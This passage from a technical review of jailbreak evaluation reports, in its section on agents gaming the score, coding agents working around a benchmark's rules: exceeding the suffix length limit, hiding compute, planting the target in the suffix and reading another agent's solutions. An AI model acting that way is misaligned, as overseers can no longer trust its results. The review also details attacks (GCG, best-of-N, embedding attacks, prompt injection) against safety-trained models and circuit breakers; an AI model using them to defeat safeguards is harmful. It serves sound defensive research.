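The opposite scoring rule also separates the two models. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which has probability pᵏ. At k = 50, the first model scores almost zero and the second scores 2%. This rule measures how reliable an attack is, which matters when an attacker gets one chance and needs it to work. Best-of-k is a better fit for an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

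### What sampling adds to five attacks

Beyer and colleagues tested how much attackers gain by moving compute from optimisation to sampling. They took the first 100 requests in HarmBench and ran GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, BEAST, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves prose prompts with a genetic algorithm. The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and a deeply aligned Llama 2 7B.

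The researchers left each attack's search unchanged, saved the prompts from every step and sampled many responses to them at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always chooses the most likely one (greedy decoding). The judge model StrongREJECT scored each response's harm from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

Sampling takes far less compute than searching. On Llama 3.1 8B, a GCG step took 3.3×10¹⁴ FLOPs and a response of 256 tokens took 3.8×10¹², so one step used about as much compute as 90 responses. For the other attacks, the ratio ranged from 35 for PAIR to 392 for REINFORCE-GCG. Sampling fifty responses after a 250-step GCG run adds about 0.2% to its compute. These figures leave out the judge. At the rate Ehghaghi and colleagues used for generating and judging a response, the fifty responses would add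 about 2%. The saving in time may be smaller, because a GPU generates long responses inefficiently unless it handles many at once.

At equal compute, sampling multiple responses raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points. It could also match the usual single-response result with about a hundredth of the compute, mostly because it needed fewer attack steps. The best number of responses for matching that result was 100 to 200. For higher levels of harm, it was at or near 500, the most that Beyer and colleagues tried in that comparison.

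The gain comes from repeated attempts rather than the randomness of sampling. A single sampled response succeeded 14.1% of the time on average and a single greedy one 16.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Results were also similar whether the researchers took all the samples from the last suffix, spread them over the whole run or concentrated them in its final stretch. Successive GCG suffixes differ by at most one token, so they probably share most of their strengths and weaknesses, unlike suffixes from separate restarts.

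### Where the failures of each model lie

The next table gives the GCG results with the ordinary target opening. The last column shows what the best-of-50 score after 250 steps would have been if every request had the model's average success probability.

| Model | 250 steps, k = 1 | 5 steps, k = 50 | 250 steps, k = 50 | Formula, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 44% | 87% | over 99% |
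| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 79% | over 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2% | 7% | 11% | 64% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 4% | 52% | 87% |

The circuit-breaker model is furthest from the formula. If its 2% success rate applied equally to every request, 64 of the 100 would have broken in fifty attempts, but only 11 did. If those 11 account for all the successes, their average success probability is about 18% per attempt. The other 89 must have probabilities close to zero, because even with p = 0.001, about four of them would have broken.

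The 2% figure is imprecise with only 100 requests, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If every request had the same 0.5% risk, the attack would still have broken 22 of them. So the failures are concentrated in roughly a tenth of the test set, and a few more responses to the same suffixes would add little. The other 89 requests may be safe, or GCG may have found poor suffixes for them. Restarts or a different attack could help to tell which.

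The deeply aligned Llama 2 gave quite different results. Sampling fifty responses after five attack steps produced a harmful response to 4% of requests, as did sampling one response after 250 steps. Sampling fifty responses after 250 steps raised this to 52%. For many requests, the longer search had increased the chance of a harmful response from almost zero to a few per cent, so a single response rarely revealed the change. An evaluator who increased only the steps or only k would have judged this defence strong.

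The number of attempts can also change how models rank. With one response, Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B, with an attack success rate of 20% against 37%, but with fifty it looked less safe, at 87% against 79%. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severely harmful responses. The eight-point difference at k = 50 is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is more cautious to conclude only that Gemma's apparent advantage disappeared. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Randomly changing the characters of a request did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

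### What optimisation changes in the responses

The probability of a harmful response is the probability that the model doesn't refuse times the probability that a non-refusal is harmful. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mostly raises the first. The harm scores fell into roughly three groups: refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or off topic, and harmful answers. As the search went on, refusals became rarer, but the harmful share of the remaining answers hardly changed, except on the deeply aligned Llama 2.

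A search can raise the best-of-k score just by making the model refuse less often. In an invented example, the search raises the share of responses that aren't refusals from 5% to 40%, and 30% of those responses are harmful both before and after. The chance that a single attempt produces a harmful response rises from 1.5% to 12%, and the best-of-50 score rises from 53% to almost 100%.

REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful responses directly, produced nearly the same pattern, even when the researchers used StrongREJECT to guide the search as well as to score the responses. This suggests that the pattern isn't simply a result of the token-forcing loss covering only the opening of a response. The researchers have no explanation for it.

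They also compared the prompt at each step with the first one, using the same number of responses for each. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently. The success rate of an attack that submits a response at every step can therefore rise just because the attack gets more attempts. Plotting best-of-k separately for each step, with the same k, shows whether the later prompts are better.

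### An objective designed for many samples

If one harmful response in fifty is enough, the search doesn't have to make a particular answer likely. It can aim for variety instead. Beyer and colleagues tried this by maximising the entropy of the model's first token, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over the allowed first tokens v, which exclude control tokens such as the one that ends a text. Suppose a model starts with "Sorry" 98% of the time and with each of two other words 1% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.11. If the suffix makes all three equally likely, the entropy rises to 1.10, and the model starts with a word other than "Sorry" two thirds of the time. The objective needs no target response, so it also avoids the stilted "Sure, here is" openings that many newer models seldom produce.

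| Model | Target opening, 5 steps | Entropy, 5 steps | Target opening, 250 steps | Entropy, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 44% | 56% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 64% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 7% | 3% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 5% | 52% | 55% |

These are best-of-50 rates. When only one response was scored after 250 steps, the entropy objective did worse than the target opening on all four models, reaching just 6% on Gemma and 1% on the deeply aligned Llama 2. Anyone using a benchmark that scored single responses would have discarded the entropy objective.

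The 55% result on Llama 2 matters most for testing defences. Deep alignment trains a model to recover from harmful openings. Beyer and colleagues suspect that the training examples cover only one family of openings, while the entropy objective leads the model to produce many others. They suggest starting a search with the entropy objective because it works faster, then switching to the target opening. For the circuit-breaker model, the evidence favours the ordinary target, though the differences are only four requests in 100.

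### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its power law

Repeated attempts can be an attack in themselves. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random changes to the characters of a request, such as its capitalisation, and sent new versions until one drew a harmful response. The method uses no gradients and no feedback from earlier attempts. With up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models of 2024. It also succeeded on 52% against a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, so the 11% that GCG reached with fifty responses was far below what attacks can achieve against that kind of defence.

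Over 500 attempts on three text models, varied requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as requests repeated unchanged. But most of the successful prompts didn't work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again at a temperature of 1, the prompts drew harmful responses from 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hughes and colleagues also found that the success rate followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts N:

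−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ

In an invented example with b = 0.3, the ASR is 50% after 1,000 attempts. Ten times as many attempts halve −ln(ASR), from 0.69 to 0.35, which raises the ASR to 71%. The researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts on text and used it to predict the ASR at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts tended to be too low for models that ended with high ASRs.

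Feng and colleagues later derived a similar law from the way p varies between requests. They assumed that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In that case the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where α depends on how many requests have a very small p. An evaluator can estimate α from n attempts per request and then predict

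ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n / N)ᵅ

If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this method predicted the score at 1,000 attempts from 100 with a mean error of 1.66 points. Estimating p for each request and using the ordinary formula gave a mean error of 12.04 points. The ordinary method is less accurate because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. A request with p = 0.005 has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly break within 1,000.

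Biroli disputes the power law. In his model, every request has a basic barrier to harmful responses, and each variation of the prompt adds a random barrier. The resulting exponent increases slowly with N instead of staying constant. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of requests in a test set. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve describes only that request, whose chance of surviving falls exponentially. His model, fitted to at most 100 variations, predicted the results for 10,000 well.

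Both models eventually reach 100%, like the curve that Howe and colleagues fitted, so an evaluator should label their results as forecasts. Both also assume that attempts are independent. They could apply to many responses to one finished suffix, but Biroli excludes iterative attacks such as GCG, in which each suffix depends on the previous one.

### Judge errors under repetition

Each additional attempt also gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag a harmless response. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, will report 39.5% of requests as broken at k = 50 even if no response is harmful. This is the best-of-k formula with the judge's false-positive rate in place of p. To keep false successes below 1% of requests at k = 50, that rate would have to be under 0.02%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*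 (2026) reports false-positive rates alongside accuracy for this reason.

The calculation shows how serious the problem could be if errors were independent, but real errors aren't. A judge seldom misreads a plain refusal but may repeatedly misread the same kind of rambling answer. Errors that cluster on a few requests produce fewer false successes than the formula predicts. In the circuit-breaker result, StrongREJECT marked only 11% of requests as broken at k = 50. Even if all of those were mistakes, the rate of independent errors could be at most about 0.23% of harmless responses.

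A low false-positive rate can still leave many false successes among the flagged responses, because harmless responses are much more common than harmful ones. In a study by Beyer and colleagues, people checked 400 of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They agreed with StrongREJECT on 59% of the greedy responses, and on 54% of the responses from sampled runs in which it had flagged only one.

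Beyer and colleagues used these figures to correct their results. If a share π of flagged responses is truly harmful and a request has m flagged responses, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − (1 − π)ᵐ

With π = 0.54, the chance that a request was truly broken is 54% if one response was flagged and 98% if five were. Most broken requests had several flagged responses, so the correction changed best-of-k rates little. The comparison of all five attacks has slightly different GCG figures from the test of objectives. In that comparison, the correction lowered GCG's best-of-50 rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 62% and its single-response rate from 32% to 25%. The drop in the single-response rate implies a precision of about 79%, whereas the stated precision of 59% would have lowered the rate to 19%.

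This correction also assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge misunderstands a request, it may wrongly flag twenty responses for the same reason, and the twentieth flag adds no evidence. The judge's precision may also differ between models. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies the same formula and finds that the attack success rate falls most for a circuit-breaker model, whose failures are often nonsense.

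*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a much less favourable picture of StrongREJECT. By its counts, people rated only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. (The paper reverses the percentages, but the counts fit its observation that labels became rarer as the harm score rose.) In one comparison, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This adjustment understates success on requests with many flagged responses, because it treats each request as if it had only one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges is a poor substitute, because the judges often agreed on the wrong verdict.

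A stricter judge helps if the evaluator tests it on groups of k responses, as well as checking its agreement with people on single responses. For k = 50, the evaluator can assemble groups of fifty responses from the same model and attack, all confirmed by people as harmless, and count how many groups contain a false alarm. If more than a few do, the evaluator can raise the judge's threshold, though the judge will then miss some real successes.

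Human checks are practical because only flagged responses need them. For each request, a reviewer can start with the highest-scoring response and stop at the first one that is truly harmful. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response, but their search had already stopped on those requests. When a reviewer rejected the response, the request counted as unbroken even though the search had used only part of its 10,000 attempts. This flattened the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 and made them appear to have reached a limit. A search should therefore resume when a reviewer rejects a flagged response.

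The last safeguard is a no-attack baseline, in which the evaluator sends each unchanged request k times, with the same temperature and judge as in the attack test. When Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama-2, the success rate with one response per request was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under a keyword check, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model with written criteria. One author read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%, so much of the apparent success was real even though no attack was used.

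The baseline shows how much an attack adds beyond repetition, but human checks are still needed to separate real successes from false ones. Beyer and colleagues' results suggest how high the baseline score can be. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling fifty responses per request produced a success on 46% of requests after five GCG steps, when at most five tokens of the suffix had changed. The remaining 245 steps raised the figure to 79%, so repeated sampling reached most of the final score with very little optimization.

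## How far tuning strengthens each attack

Almost every attack has settings for steps, suffix length and repeated attempts, and each attack also has settings of its own. GCG needs a number of candidates per step and a shortlist size, MAC needs a momentum value, and ADC needs a learning rate and a number of parallel starts. Researchers who compare a new attack with older ones often run the older ones at the values in the released code. This can make the older attacks look weaker than they are, and a defence tested only against them look stronger than it is.

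*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* ran public versions of several older attacks at close to their default settings but stopped every run after 300 iterations, although AdvPrefix normally runs for 1,000 and COLD-Attack for 2,000. The cap makes the step counts equal, but the other default settings probably suit the longer runs better.

Copying a baseline's success rate from the literature is also risky, because published figures vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published GCG success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. A new attack that reached 60% would beat only three of them. The paper attributes the spread to GCG's randomness, though differences in steps and judges probably matter as much. In the paper's own runs, GCG did little better than the plain prompt on two models, perhaps partly because the runs stopped early when they found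 no better candidate. The paper says its results should be read as relative to that weak baseline.

### A test with random targets

*Claudini* offers the broadest comparison of default and tuned attacks. It gave 33 published attacks the same harmless task of making a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt was only a 15-token suffix, and each run had a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, that is enough for about 550 GCG steps with 512 candidates, or about 4,500 ADC steps with 16 starts. Both are close to the usual length of a run, so the budget didn't put either attack at a disadvantage.

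Random targets help isolate the quality of the optimiser. An attack aimed at "Sure, here is" may do well because its template makes the model more likely to comply, or because it puts extra weight on the first word. A sequence such as "lamp seven orchard slow" has no meaning to exploit, and no shorter phrase implies it, so the attack has to rely on search. The test also needs no judge or harmful text.

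To keep the comparison clean, the researchers removed parts of the attacks that were designed for jailbreaks. They took out TAO's penalty on refusals, PGD's extra weight on the first token, and the template in the template-and-search attack. They point out that a low rank in this test therefore doesn't mean an attack is weak at jailbreaking. For example, REINFORCE-GCG had doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B in its own paper, but it ranked near the bottom here after the researchers replaced its judge with a count of matching tokens.

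The losses appear to be averages per target token. The paper's formula sums over the target, but its pseudocode averages, and the size of the reported losses is consistent with an average. A model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token, and the weakest attacks on Llama-2 have losses between 11 and 15. If the losses are averages, a loss of 4.43 means a typical target token has a probability of 1.2%, and a loss of 3.26 means 3.8%, both far too low to force all ten tokens.

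### What tuning changed

The researchers picked 25 of the attacks with the lowest average losses and gave each one 100 trials with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose promising new settings. They did all the tuning on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, then tested the 12 best configurations on new targets and on five models, including Qwen.

The table shows nine of the twelve attacks. The second and third columns are mean losses over the five models, and the last two give the change on Qwen and the average change on the other four. Negative changes are improvements. I-GCG here is the version that alters the gradient, and I-GCG-LSGM is the same attack without its second technique. AttnGCG adds a term that rewards attention to the suffix.

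| Attack | Default | Tuned | Change on Qwen | Change on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | −2.30 | −0.88 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 | −1.82 | −0.94 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 | −1.80 | −0.69 |
| MC-GCG | 3.88 | 3.20 | −1.24 | −0.55 |
| Mask-GCG | 5.62 | 5.18 | −1.09 | −0.28 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 | −1.58 | +0.08 |
| AttnGCG | 3.76 | 3.68 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| TAO | 3.26 | 3.46 | +0.39 | +0.15 |
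| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 | −3.38 | +2.80 |

At default settings, seven of the published attacks had a lower mean loss than GCG. Tuned GCG matches or beats all of those results except that of I-GCG-LSGM, which is 0.03 lower. A paper that compared TAO with untuned GCG could report an improvement of 1.17, but tuning GCG would erase it. Some later ideas still help when both attacks are tuned. Tuned I-GCG has a mean loss of 2.51, against 3.26 for tuned GCG. The researchers urge those proposing new attacks to compare them with tuned baselines or to tune both sides in the same way.

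The smaller changes, for AttnGCG and TAO, may be noise, because the loss for most entries varies by one or two points from target to target.

The table has no tuned result for PGD, so it is unclear how much tuning helped it. PGD's default loss of 4.44, level with GCG's, was low enough to place it among the 25 attacks that were tuned, so its tuned version presumably missed the final twelve.

### Why some attacks gained and others didn't

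Part of the pattern comes from overfitting, which the held-out tests measured directly. Settings can fit the training targets too closely because the search keeps the best-scoring of 100 trials, and that score partly reflects luck. If 100 configurations were equally good and random variation between runs had a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner would still look about 1.25 points better than it is. For I-GCG-LSGM, tuning lowered the training loss by 2.08 but the loss on new Qwen targets by only 1.57, so about a quarter of the gain did not carry over. TAO's tuned settings were no better than its defaults on new targets, even on the model used for tuning.

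Settings can also overfit to the model they were tuned on, and ADC is the extreme case. Tuning strengthened it more than any other attack on new Qwen targets but weakened it on every other model.

| ADC | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| Tuned on Qwen | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 |

On Llama-2, the tuned version did slightly worse than even guessing.

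One plausible reason ADC's settings transfer so poorly between models is that the size of its steps depends on the size of the gradient. ADC multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and adds the result to its token weights, so a gradient ten times as large would move the weights ten times as far. A learning rate that suits one model may therefore be much too large or too small for another. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, so multiplying every value by ten would leave its shortlist unchanged.

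The number of starts can add to the problem. ADC averages the loss over its K starts, so the gradient that start k receives is

(1/K) · ∇Lₖ

Doubling the number of starts halves the size of each start's updates unless the learning rate doubles too. An automated search over both settings has to find this relationship by trial and error.

The learning rate schedule may also matter. Hu and colleagues blamed ADC's slow progress at low losses on its large, fixed learning rate, but they decided against lowering the rate over time because that would add more settings to tune. In their own tests, however, the attack was robust to the learning rate and depended strongly on momentum, which counts against an explanation based on the learning rate alone. A direct test would apply the Qwen settings to Llama-2 and change them one at a time, but *Claudini* doesn't report one.

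The simplest explanation for TAO and AttnGCG is that their defaults were already near their best, though this too is untested. A search of 100 trials may find nothing better because no better settings exist or because it covered the wrong range.

Overfitting to the model is harmless if the evaluator tunes each attack separately on the model under test, as an attacker with the weights could. Overfitting to the requests does inflate the score, so the tuning has to use requests from outside the final test. The evaluator should also keep the default configuration as a candidate. With tuned ADC on Qwen and default ADC on the other four models, ADC's mean loss would have been 3.79 instead of 6.03.

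### Letting agents change the algorithm

Optuna can adjust an attack's settings but can't rewrite its code. In its main experiment, *Claudini* asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model running as a coding agent, to write better optimisers, and gave it the code and results of the existing attacks. The agent ran 100 experiments with random targets, first on Qwen, then on Llama-2 and Gemma-7B.

By the sixth experiment, ADC with I-GCG's adjustment to the gradient had reached a lower training loss than Optuna's best result across all 25 attacks. Later versions merged two ADC variants and changed the settings many times. One change was to sum the loss over the starts instead of averaging it, so the size of the updates no longer depended on the number of starts.

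The best hybrid tied with one of its earlier versions for the lowest mean loss on held-out targets, but it wasn't the best attack on every model.

| Attack | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADC, default | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
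| ADC hybrid | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

On Llama-2, tuned GCG beat the hybrid by a wide margin, even though the agent had spent 44 of its experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, plain ADC at its default settings performed best. A benchmark that ran only the attack with the best average would underestimate how easy these two models are to control.

Changing the algorithm seems to have mattered more than changing the settings. An early version of the hybrid had a loss of 0.63 on new Qwen targets, while ADC with tuned settings and no new parts had 5.24. The same gradient adjustment did not improve PGD when the agent tried it there, so its benefit depends on the method it is combined with. The researchers saw no fundamentally new ideas in the agent's work, which mostly recombined and retuned published methods.

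The comparison with Optuna isn't quite even. Optuna had 2,500 trials, 25 times as many as the agent, but it worked on one model while the agent worked on three. Some of the hybrid's success on unfamiliar models may come from the agent's use of three models. In a separate run on Qwen, though, an agent based on Kimi K2.6 found the same combination of ADC and gradient adjustment, with different values for three settings, and reached a held-out loss of 0.24. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 did less well, with losses of 2.10 and 3.64. The loss for tuned I-GCG-LSGM was 2.45.

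The hybrids also worked on a task no agent had optimised them for. The researchers tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, by planting an instruction in each of 50 documents. An attack succeeded if the model output the word "Hacked" instead of doing what the user had asked. With 10¹⁸ FLOPs per attack, the best hybrids succeeded on all 50 documents and the best tuned baseline on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the Kimi agent's hybrid reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

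The researchers fed the suffixes to the model as tokens and didn't check that the decoded text would produce the same tokens again. Some of the successes might therefore fail for an attacker who can only send text. The baselines ran under the same rules, so the ranking is more reliable than the 100% figure.

### Soft steps and discrete steps

The winning hybrid searches over blends of tokens, while most of the attacks it beat swap individual tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* compared these two kinds of step within a single run. Its attack, Soft-GCG, blends tokens with the same random sampling as GBDA but gradually lowers the temperature, so that each position is nearly a single token by the end.

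The researchers split 500 steps on Llama-2 into all soft, all discrete, 250 of each, or 400 soft steps followed by 100 discrete ones. Runs with more soft steps did better, and Soft-GCG alone matched GCG, although the researchers had expected to need discrete steps at the end to repair the damage from converting blends to tokens.

Runs with the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute. With the 128 candidates used here, a GCG step takes about as much computation as 44 plain relaxation steps, so the run with 250 of each used over 20 times as much compute as the run with only relaxation steps. This estimate agrees with measured times over 500 steps, where relaxation was 43 times faster than GCG. In the longer comparison, Soft-GCG took 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81, a ratio of about 33.

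The evidence for Soft-GCG's speed is convincing, but the evidence for its success is much weaker. The short runs used only ten test requests, and the long ones produced a single suffix for each configuration, so one lucky run could decide the result. The researchers also counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. In another of the paper's experiments, a GCG suffix for Llama-2 scored 76% by that check but 0% according to two trained classifiers, and even plain requests with no suffix scored 39% by the phrase check. Most of Soft-GCG's apparent successes may therefore be harmless responses that lack those phrases.

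The random-target results give another reason for caution. GBDA, the attack most similar to Soft-GCG among the 33 tested, ranked in the bottom half, with a mean loss of about 11. On Llama-2 it did worse than uniform guessing. Soft-GCG's stronger results may come from lowering the temperature during the run, or the phrase check may be easier to satisfy than a random target. Running Soft-GCG on random targets would help distinguish these explanations.

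The researchers also tested Soft-GCG on four of Google's Gemma 3 models. It scored 100% on the smallest, but that model's output had become incoherent. On the others, success fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They take the decline as a sign that larger models resist such attacks better at this level of compute. But they chose the settings partly from their Llama-2 experiments, and ADC's results show how badly a soft attack's settings can transfer. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens is about eight times as large as Llama-2's, so the attack has about eight times as many weights to optimise at each position. An evaluator would need to tune the attack on the 12-billion-parameter model itself before treating the zero as a measure of robustness.

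*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) tests a soft attack whose inputs are never converted back to text. The attack optimised 20 free input vectors to reproduce a chosen pattern of internal activity, with the harmless goal of making a model reply in German. It got German replies to 97% of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Qwen3-1.7B. The paper compares this attack with its token-based version and concludes that the discrete search is the bottleneck. That may be right, but free vectors can also express inputs that no text can, so some of the gap between the two versions may remain however well the search over tokens works.

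### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to lower the loss without building a better attack. In one of the project's runs, Claude ran out of real improvements and began working around the test's rules. It made the suffix longer than the limit and tried random seeds until it found a good one. Then it started each run from the best suffix of the previous run, and finally tested every swap of token pairs. The training loss fell sharply, but these versions were no more effective on held-out targets.

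Each trick makes comparisons unfair in a different way. A seed search deliberately exploits the luck that inflates the results of Optuna's best trials, and a seed that suits one target has no advantage on the next. A chain of warm starts hides compute. If twenty runs each continue from the one before, the last suffix has taken twenty budgets to find, but the results show only one.

Testing on held-out targets reveals seeds and suffixes that work only on the training targets. But a suffix that exceeds the length limit could also help on new targets, so the test software has to enforce that limit itself.

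Within eight attempts, the agent based on GPT-5.5 put the ten-token target into the 15-token starting suffix. This worked on every new target and gave the lowest held-out loss of any method, 0.04. The researchers had chosen random targets so that only real optimisation could succeed. They knew that an instruction to repeat the target would fit into the suffix, but none of the published attacks had found such an instruction. They told the agent to stop using the trick and left that version out of the main comparison.

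The shortcut was of little use, which became clear only when the task changed. The table compares the loss on new Qwen targets with success against Meta-SecAlign-70B.

| Method | Held-out loss on Qwen | ASR on Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's shortcut | 0.04 | below the best tuned baseline |
| Kimi's hybrid | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude's hybrid, lowest mean loss | 0.27 | 98% |
| Claude's hybrid, another version | 0.41 | 100% |
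| GPT-5.5's best without the shortcut | 2.10 | 92% |
| Best tuned baseline | not comparable | 82% |

A builder who uses random targets can close this loophole by making the suffix shorter than the target. An agent may find other loopholes, so it is safer to also hold out a second task that no one has used for development.

Agents that run at the same time also need to be isolated from each other. In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from a point before this happened.

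### Whether a lower loss means more jailbreaks

The default and tuned results are all loss values, while a jailbreak benchmark reports a success rate. Tuning might improve an attack a lot on one measure without improving it on the other.

Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, examined GCG suffixes that failed on Llama-2 despite a low loss. The first target token was still improbable, even though the later ones had low loss. The model therefore began with a refusal, and the rest of its response followed from that.

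The average hides this, as an invented example with a 15-token target shows. One suffix gives the opening token a probability of 5% and each of the other fourteen 99%. A second suffix gives every token 70%.

| | Probability of the first token | Mean loss per token | Greedy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suffix | 5% | 0.21 | probably starts with another word |
| Second suffix | 70% | 0.36 | reproduces the target |

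An optimiser that uses only the mean would keep the first suffix, which will probably fail. This is why PGD originally gave the opening token extra weight. The extra weight has no purpose with random targets, so *Claudini* removed it. As a result, *Claudini*'s ranking may put PGD lower than a jailbreak test would.

Liao and Sun then tested every candidate that GCG had generated, instead of only the one with the lowest loss. On 30 requests, the success rate on Llama-2 rose from 20% to 77%, and each broken request had over 12,000 working suffixes on average. The usual choice of a single suffix therefore misses many that work. The higher rate also reflects an enormous number of attempts per request, so it doesn't show that the loss is useless. In the run that Liao and Sun plotted, suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work.

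*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) found the same tendency with a different attack, in which language models rewrite the prompt using the target's loss as feedback. On average, successful attempts started and ended with a lower loss than failed ones.

The tendency can fail when the objective is poor. When *Creating Steering Vectors* doubled the strength of the internal pattern its vectors had to reproduce, Qwen3-1.7B's rate of German replies fell from 93% to 70%, because many responses were empty. A defence can also break the link. In the TrapSuffix runs, the loss kept falling for 4,000 steps without one success. *Snare* (2026), which describes the same defence, reports that removing one part of that defence's training objective raised the attack's loss even higher than the full defence did. The researchers still consider that part necessary, so they don't treat a higher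 loss as proof of a better defence.

Apart from the shortcut, the Meta-SecAlign results support using the loss as a guide, but they come from an easy case. An attack there succeeds if the model outputs the target word, so the loss measures success almost exactly, which it doesn't do for harmful requests.

An evaluator can therefore use the loss early in tuning, when it takes little compute to calculate and shows progress long before the first jailbreak. The final choice should be based on judged responses. The evaluator could run the default configuration and the four or five with the lowest loss on development requests, then keep the one with the highest ASR.

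## What tuned attacks show about strong defences

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the defence now known as circuit breakers and reported that GCG succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to the defended Llama-3. Sixteen months later, other researchers reported 100% success against circuit breakers with a text-only attack. In between, people had tried a different optimiser, different targets and a different objective. Each change tests a different explanation for a low attack success rate (ASR).

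### The original circuit-breaker results

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on two sets of text. The first contained harmful answers. On these, the training penalised any resemblance between the model's internal activations and those of the original model:

loss = max(0, cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the old and new activations. The loss is 1 if they point the same way and 0 once they are at right angles. The second set contained ordinary conversations, and there the training kept the activations close to the originals. The researchers expected this to work even against attacks that nobody had thought of yet, because the defence acts on the harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

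They tested the models on HarmBench requests. The table gives the ASR for five of their ten tests. Prefilling means writing the start of a compliant answer into the response and letting the model continue.

| Attack | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, circuit breakers | Mistral, original | Mistral, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
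| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |

The embedding attack in the last row was probably badly tuned. It could set its input vectors to any values, so it should nearly always have succeeded on a model without an added defence, yet it failed on almost a fifth of requests to the original Llama-3. If the attack was badly tuned, the 9.6% is weak evidence about the defended model.

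### Three changes to the embedding attack

In July 2024, two outside researchers made three small changes to the embedding attack and reached an ASR of 100% on the released circuit-breaker models. They did no further tuning.

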